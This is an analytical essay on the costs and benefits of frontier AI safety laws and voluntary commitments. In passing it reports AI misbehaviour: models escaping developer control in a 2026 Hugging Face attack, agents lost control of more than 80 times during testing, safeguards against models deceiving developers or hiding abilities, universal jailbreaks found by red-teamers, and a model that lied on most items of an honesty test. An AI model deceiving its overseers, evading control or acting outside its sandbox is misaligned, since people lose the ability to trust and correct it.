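On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) gives the accord's subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses the accord under that name. Counting the two names as separate commitments would overstate the evidence that companies are improving.

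The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four things they agreed to set up: internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, independent outside assessments, and a board committee to oversee them all. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". Londono considers it "in many ways a positive step", but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

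The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies as committing to the accord's steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies." They added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Taken at face value, this is a promise that the baseline, b, will stay high with or without a law. But several companies did not keep all the promises they signed in 2023 and 2024, which is a reason for caution.

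Some of the promises now have deadlines. On December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but they may struggle to find out what the auditor examines.

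If the companies that signed the accord hire auditors, the Illinois audit will add less cost than it seemed to when the law passed. The accord's audits cover controls, monitoring and detection, while Illinois also requires an auditor to check frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. If half the work is the same, b would rise from 0 to 0.5, and the added fee for the medium audit in the earlier estimate would fall from $720,000 to $360,000. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, so it gives no reason to change b for them.

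The accord may be partly a response to the law. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July, almost three months before the companies promised to hire auditors, so large developers already expected to need an auditor by 2028. They also faced growing pressure from the federal government. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and that a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. The companies may also have hoped that self-regulation would make new federal rules less likely. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4.

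### Practice adopted because companies expected a law

The EPA's warning about companies that act in expectation of a rule applies here. If an analyst treats their early work as business as usual and subtracts it, the expected law appears to cost and achieve very little.

The timing of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is weak evidence that the company acted in expectation of Illinois's SB 315. Mondaq reports that OpenAI released the framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and describes the framework as "expressly designed to align with" the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. But in its announcement of May 28, OpenAI (2026) names only California's law and the EU code as examples of the requirements it had in mind. California's law had been in force for almost five months by then, and the European duties for longer, so these existing laws are enough to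 explain the framework.

OpenAI says that it uses the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and its separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for its legal duties and its voluntary policy. Comparing a company's two documents would show which practices it says it follows without a legal duty. For practices that appear in both, the comparison can't show whether the company would keep them without the law.

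The history of the first frameworks gives mixed evidence on whether developers would keep them without a law. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before California's legislature had considered SB 1047, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. That suggests developers were worried about their models and imitated a competitor. But they may also have wanted or expected a law. Anthropic says it hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform laws, and the EU was already negotiating its AI Act.

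Suppose the invented developer from the earlier examples adopted all its existing practices only because it expected a law. The expectation and the law together then cost $16 million a year, including $1 million for legal force, and prevent the full $25 million of harm. The net gain from regulation as a whole is $9 million a year, compared with $2.5 million in the static estimate.

Both calculations can be right because they measure different things. The larger figures cover what regulation has cost and achieved since companies began to expect it. A legislator deciding on a single bill should instead ask what companies would do if that bill failed. Companies might keep their practices if they still expected another state or Congress to act, and drop some if they expected no law at all. The baseline for one bill therefore depends on how likely the others are to pass. If Congress overrode the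 state laws without replacing them, it could remove both the legal duties and the expectation of regulation that supports the voluntary practices.

### Two studies of the chemical industry

Nobody seems to have measured how much the expectation of laws changed AI developers' behavior. Economists and management researchers have studied a similar question in the American chemical industry, where factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA since the late 1980s. Many of these releases were legal, so companies could choose to reduce them before any rule required it.

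*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) begins with a theory of why companies reduce pollution before a law requires it. People who want such a law must spend time and money organizing to win it. Companies can avoid the law by reducing pollution just enough that a campaign no longer seems worth the effort. They would stop short of what the law would have required, because otherwise they would gain little by acting first. The theory predicts larger voluntary reductions where people can organize more easily.

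To test this, Maxwell and colleagues compared toxic releases across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, assuming that well-organized environmentalists are more likely to win a law. They found that companies reduced toxic releases more where membership was higher. They also showed that voluntary reductions can, under certain conditions, leave both companies and the public better off, because nobody has to pay for the political fight.

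Membership is an imperfect measure of the threat. A state with many conservationists may also have customers who avoid polluters, employees who complain and newspapers that publish the figures. Any of these could lead a company to reduce its releases, even if it expected no new law. The comparison between states can't show why a particular company cut its releases. It is reasonable evidence that political pressure reduces pollution before a law passes, but it doesn't give a percentage that analysts could apply to AI developers.

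King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied whether members of Responsible Care, a voluntary program, did better than other companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the program in the United States after a 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow environmental, health and safety codes, but the program had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

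King and Lenox used the same federal reports to compare members' and nonmembers' facilities from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for size, industry and chemical toxicity. Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies when they joined. After the program began, they improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

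Companies in the study were not assigned to the program at random, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the researchers could not measure. Responsible Care covered more than toxic releases, and a company might have improved its accident prevention without reducing its routine pollution. If nonmembers copied the program's codes, the comparison would understate its effect. The association later added outside certification, so the results don't describe the program in its current form.

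The two studies are compatible. Companies may reduce pollution under the threat of a law, even though membership in a voluntary program is a poor guide to which companies are doing so. For AI, this supports counting part of existing practice as an effect of regulation, and giving little weight to signatures on the Seoul commitments or the White House accord. Both results depended on yearly pollution figures that a federal law required companies to publish. AI safety has no comparable measure, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical test of this kind.

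### Four baselines

The next table shows four possible baselines for the invented developer. The first three use the figures from the earlier comparison of static and dynamic baselines. The fourth assumes the developer would have done none of the required work if it had never expected a law.

| Without the law, the developer's practice | Business-as-usual share (b) | Added cost compared with the static estimate | Added cost per year |
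|---|---|---|---|
| persists | Stays the same | The same | $6.2 million |
| weakens | Falls | Higher | $10.8 million |
| strengthens | Rises | Lower | $3.6 million |
| would never have arisen | 0 | Highest | $16 million |

The best assumption differs by duty. It seems best to assume that the leading developers will keep publishing safety frameworks and system cards for the next few years, because these documents are fairly cheap to maintain and the companies have published them for some time. Outside audits are more likely to become common, at least at the six companies that signed the accord. Developers could keep or drop expensive safeguards, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show, so an analyst should report a range for them.

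The figure for weakening practice is also based on the assumption that the law would prevent the decline. That is reasonable for the Illinois audit and for the EU code's minimum levels of testing and security, but less so for SB 53, which lets a developer promise fewer tests and then run fewer. If a developer does this, the gross cost of complying falls along with b, so the added cost rises by less than the table shows.

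The last row is an upper limit, since at least some developers would probably have tested their models even if no government had shown interest. It also includes costs that companies took on before any state law passed, so it does not measure the cost of a single bill.

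## What changes when a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty?

Even if a developer keeps running the same tests, following the same framework and publishing the same system cards, its costs rise once a law requires them, because it must then be able to prove what it did and defend what it published. This increase is L, the cost of legal force, in the formula for added cost. The earlier examples put L at $1 million a year without breaking it down.

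### What legal force costs

Legal review is the most routine change. A checklist for company lawyers on Mondaq recommends that a developer's chief lawyer review the safety framework, every transparency report and every incident report under California's SB 53, and that companies define terms the statute leaves undefined. For example, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, so it has to decide whether the 15 days start when an engineer notices odd behavior or when a manager confirms the cause.

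A developer also has to keep more records. If it removes trade secrets from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, according to the statute's text in AGORA. Other records are useful as evidence. In an August 2026 multistate letter about the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. A developer that had checked would need a dated record to answer such a letter.

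A legal duty also carries penalties. In California, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

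New York's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million.

Even a developer that follows the rules faces some risk of an investigation or a mistaken fine. A fine moves money from the company to the government, so it is a cost to the company but not to society as a whole. The time lawyers spend on the case is a cost to both the company and society.

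Employees protected by SB 53 can also sue over retaliation, although private parties can't sue over the law's other duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). According to Mondaq, once an employee has shown that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. A developer that dismissed a safety researcher for poor work would therefore need good records of that work. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Such suits should be rare because few people are protected.

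The last component is the lost option to relax a practice quickly. Its expected cost is

p × S

where p is the chance that the company would have wanted to relax the practice and S is what relaxing it would have saved.

The first invented developer spends $8 million a year on testing that it would do even without the law. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will want to halve this spending. If the law forbids the cut, the expected cost is 0.1 × $4 million, or $400,000. SB 53 allows the cut if the developer revises its framework and publishes its reasons within 30 days. If preparing the revision delays the cut by a month, the developer loses a twelfth of the year's saving, and the expected cost falls to about $33,000.

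The next table adds up the components for this developer, using the earlier lawyers' wage of about $100 an hour. All the hours and probabilities are invented.

| Component | Assumption | If the developer can revise its framework | If the law sets a fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | 2,000 hours | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Records | 2,000 hours | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Investigations and penalties | 5% chance of $2 million in legal costs, 1% chance of a $1 million penalty | $110,000 | $110,000 |
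| Whistleblower suits | 2% chance of a $2 million case | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Lost option | 10% chance of wanting to save $4 million | $33,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $583,000 | $950,000 |

The hourly rate matters more than any of the probabilities. At $300 an hour, review and records would cost $1.2 million by themselves.

An analyst can easily count the lost option twice. If there is a 10 percent chance that the developer's business-as-usual share b for testing would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, its expected b is 0.76. On a gross testing cost of $10 million, that 0.04 drop comes to $400,000, the same amount as in the table. If the analyst uses a dynamic baseline, b already reflects this amount, so L should leave it out.

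### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public dispute over a developer's compliance with its own framework under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models at that level to have extra safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

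The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as being "confident" that it complied with SB 53. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

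OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and concedes that it could be read as requiring the safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy. It says it will clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI monitored staff use of the model only after the fact, and says this would not have been an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use.

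OpenAI's defense therefore depends on the model's lack of autonomy. But the same system card reports that government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. This makes the results of substitute tests less reassuring, although it does not prove that the model could operate alone, because the testers were experts who used it in their own work.

Several critics rejected OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supported SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which made the accusation, but she is right that no independent body could have settled the question before the release.

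The public evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism of OpenAI, which noticed that its framework could require something it hadn't done and explained its preferred reading on the day of release instead of amending the text first. A court would have to decide whether that broke the law. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the rule on false statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. Amending the text would probably have taken a few days of legal work, which costs much less than a $1 million penalty.

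California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Hugging Face attack in July revived the argument. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder as saying a model that spent days on the attack clearly had long-range autonomy. That is a good reason to ask what safeguards the later models had, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not one of the two models OpenAI named.

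Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

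IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is under SB 53. The state wants a court order, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the court order and the return of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

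OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The lawsuit affects the estimate of L because it relies on laws older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a similar accusation by Florida about ChatGPT. A developer that advertises its safety work therefore needs some legal review even without SB 53. If the invented developer's lawyers would spend 1,200 of their 2,000 hours on that review anyway, SB 53 adds only 800 hours, or about $80,000.

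Laws against deception do not require a company to make safety commitments, so a developer worried about being sued for deception could stop publishing them. SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it.

### Do developers promise less?

Making safety commitments legally enforceable gives developers a reason to promise less or write more vaguely, because they can't be held to commitments they never made. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for SB 53 comes from Anthropic. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

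If she is right, SB 53 made only the weaker document enforceable as a framework. Anthropic's more detailed promises remained public, though, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too. Anthropic could openly change its voluntary policy, but it would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the policy while ignoring it.

OpenAI similarly split its commitments in May 2026, when it published a separate framework for its legal requirements. The Midas Project had based its February accusation on the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan described in July as a voluntary commitment. The same accusation could now be harder to bring under SB 53. The dispute may not have prompted the change, since OpenAI also had to meet European rules.

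Precise promises carry the most legal risk. In August 2025, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, and that xAI argued the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but under it a company in xAI's position could face a penalty. The easiest way to avoid one would be to replace the number with a phrase such as "acceptable honesty."

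Strict rules can also influence how companies interpret their tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The policy was voluntary, and a legal penalty could increase the pressure.

Companies might also become less candid. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI says that outside attackers spent 3,526 hours trying to break part of its safeguards and found six complete "universal jailbreaks," methods that reliably got the model to give forbidden answers. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a cautious lawyer could have removed much of this detail. Outside researchers would then lose useful information, and estimates of compliance costs would not include that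 loss.

Some evidence points the other way. On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to make its framework's wording more explicit, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached. But a framework can become longer and still contain fewer enforceable promises. Nobody seems to have compared every developer's wording before and after SB 53, so the size of the effect is unknown.

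### If companies do this anyway, why pass a law?

Benjamin Mueller raised this objection in Tech Monitor during the 2021 dispute over the EU AI Act. His logic is sound if b is 1 for every duty, at every company and in every future year, because the law then changes nothing and the public gets no benefit in return for L. The European Commission answered that the protection of rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies," which amounts to claiming that b is below 1 somewhere, or will be later. Supporters of the American laws have made the same claim more specifically.

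One reply is that a law binds companies that lag behind. The California and New York legislatures both found that some developers do not report consistently or sufficiently. A lagging company has to pay for anything more the law makes it do. In the earlier example, the less careful developer's cost beyond existing practice was $12.4 million, compared with $5.2 million for the leader. For SB 53, both the benefit and the cost are smaller than that example suggests, because the law lets a company describe weak practices and then follow them. The reply is stronger for the EU code, which sets minimum levels of testing and security.

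Supporters also argue that a law stops companies from weakening their practices later. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient." Several companies have since loosened theirs. But if a law prevents this, the company loses the money it would have saved, which is the lost option in the table. Counting the protection as a benefit while leaving out this cost would be inconsistent.

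SB 53 gives only weak protection against developers weakening their safety commitments. A developer can revise its framework openly, and it may have little reason to do so before breaking it. If a developer could save $4 million by secretly breaking a promise and had a 25 percent chance of getting caught, a single $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $250,000. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would not outweigh the saving unless the state could prove more than four violations or the damage to the company's reputation was large. Gallagher makes the same point by comparing the maximum penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

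Another argument for a law is that it lets outsiders check a company's claims. SB 53 deserves little credit for The Midas Project's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI was already voluntarily publishing the kinds of documents the comparison required. The law's contribution was to let the attorney general act on it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that judges and juries in other lawsuits could also use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

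Making claims checkable also costs money, because it requires legal review, records and sometimes an auditor. The benefit is greater when the promises are specific. Gallagher warns that an auditor could give Anthropic's compliance framework a good result simply because the framework is easy to follow.

A rule that applies to every developer can also remove the advantage of skipping safety work. Suppose two developers each spend $5 million a year on a set of tests. One drops the tests, saves the $5 million, and takes $8 million in profit from the other by releasing its models sooner. The other then does the same and wins back its $8 million. Both companies now test less, neither has gained customers, and each saves $5 million a year.

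A law that kept both companies testing would therefore cost them $10 million a year compared with that outcome. Ignoring the added cost of making the tests legally binding, the law would be worth passing if the tests prevented more than $10 million in harm a year. To protect a careful company from losing $8 million to a careless one, the law would have to apply to both and set a minimum level of testing. Under SB 53, the second company could still drop its tests if it first changed its framework.

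The Commission believed that most companies already had quality management systems. Mueller also said that if officials really thought these systems would cost companies nothing, they should offer to reimburse any spending on them. For the invented developer, a fair reimbursement would be the added cost of $6.2 million, not the gross cost of $15 million. A government that made this offer would have to work out b for each company, and every company would have a reason to say that it had never planned to do the work.

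### Who pays, and what happens to competition

For leading developers, most of the added cost comes from their existing practices becoming legally binding and from the few duties they did not already perform. Lagging companies must also pay for documents, procedures and, under stricter laws, better testing. A leader can therefore reasonably support a law that a lagging competitor opposes.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was expanding such monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so the rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to propose the rule, though the rule could still be a good one.

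xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has resisted disclosure more than its rivals. It sued to block AB 2013, a different California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, in a commentary on the case, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and had already posted their disclosures. SpaceXAI argues that the law reveals trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

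Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a lower court refused to suspend AB 2013 and that SpaceXAI's challenge to the law is now before a federal appeals court. A broad free speech ruling for SpaceXAI could endanger the transparency duties in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies could still publish frameworks, but the frameworks might lose their legal force and the cost that comes with it.

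Fixed costs matter more for companies near the revenue threshold. The first hypothetical developer's added cost of $6.2 million would be 1.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.03 percent for one with $20 billion. California's legislators originally set the threshold at $100 million, where the same cost would have been 6.2 percent.

A company with revenue just below the $500 million threshold might in theory avoid growing past it. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar as profit, it needs about $31 million more in revenue to cover $6.2 million in new costs. A company that expects $510 million in revenue would be slightly better off stopping at $500 million for that year. Few frontier developers are likely to do this, because they are trying to grow by much more than $31 million. A company also can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in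 a small subsidiary, since the laws count the revenue of affiliates.

Smaller frontier developers have some duties under SB 53 too, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones.

The computing threshold could also give later competitors an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that training methods often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would need only 6 × 10^25 in 16 months, which is below the legal threshold. A later competitor could then sell an equally capable model without the duties its rivals had to meet. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

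SB 53 can apply to foreign developers, because its definitions refer to anyone who has trained a model above a computing threshold and do not mention where the company is based. A Chinese company that offered such a model in California would have the same duties as OpenAI if its revenue also exceeded $500 million. Alibaba's revenue is far above that, but it is uncertain whether any of its models meets the computing threshold. Enforcement would be harder against a company with few employees or assets in the United States. If a foreign developer ignored the law without penalty, its American competitors would bear a cost that it did not.

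### The race with China

Opponents of regulation often argue that even small costs matter when countries are competing to build the best models. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* reports that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that strict rules could burden California's leading companies in a global AI race. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and signed an order aimed at blocking state safety laws.

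The argument is more convincing about time than about money, because a few million dollars will not decide a race between companies that spend billions, but a delay of several months might. If an American developer had a six-month lead over its closest Chinese competitor, a three-month wait for approval would halve its lead in released products.

SB 53 requires no waiting period before release. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and it needs nobody's approval. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as lighter and more flexible than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed a year before he signed SB 53. The Reason Foundation, which favors free markets, also thinks the law leaves room for experimentation, but it worries that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality.

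The EU code is more likely to cause delays, because it treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most outside evaluations. If a developer waited four weeks before every release, each product would launch four weeks late, but the delays would not add up unless the developer also stopped work on the next model. Research staff could normally continue, so the wait would slow a country's technical progress less than it would hurt sales.

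Some safety duties could help a country keep its lead. A competitor that stole a model's weights would save the whole cost of training it, so better security is useful to a developer even if only the race matters. A serious accident can also delay a developer longer than complying with the laws does. One example is OpenAI's 11-day halt in the autumn of 2026, which no state law had ordered.

In the European dispute, the Commission went further and argued that rules would increase public trust and make European AI easier to export. Mueller replied that there was no evidence a lack of trust was holding back European start-ups. Neither claim is very relevant to frontier developers in the United States, whose sales have grown quickly with and without safety laws.
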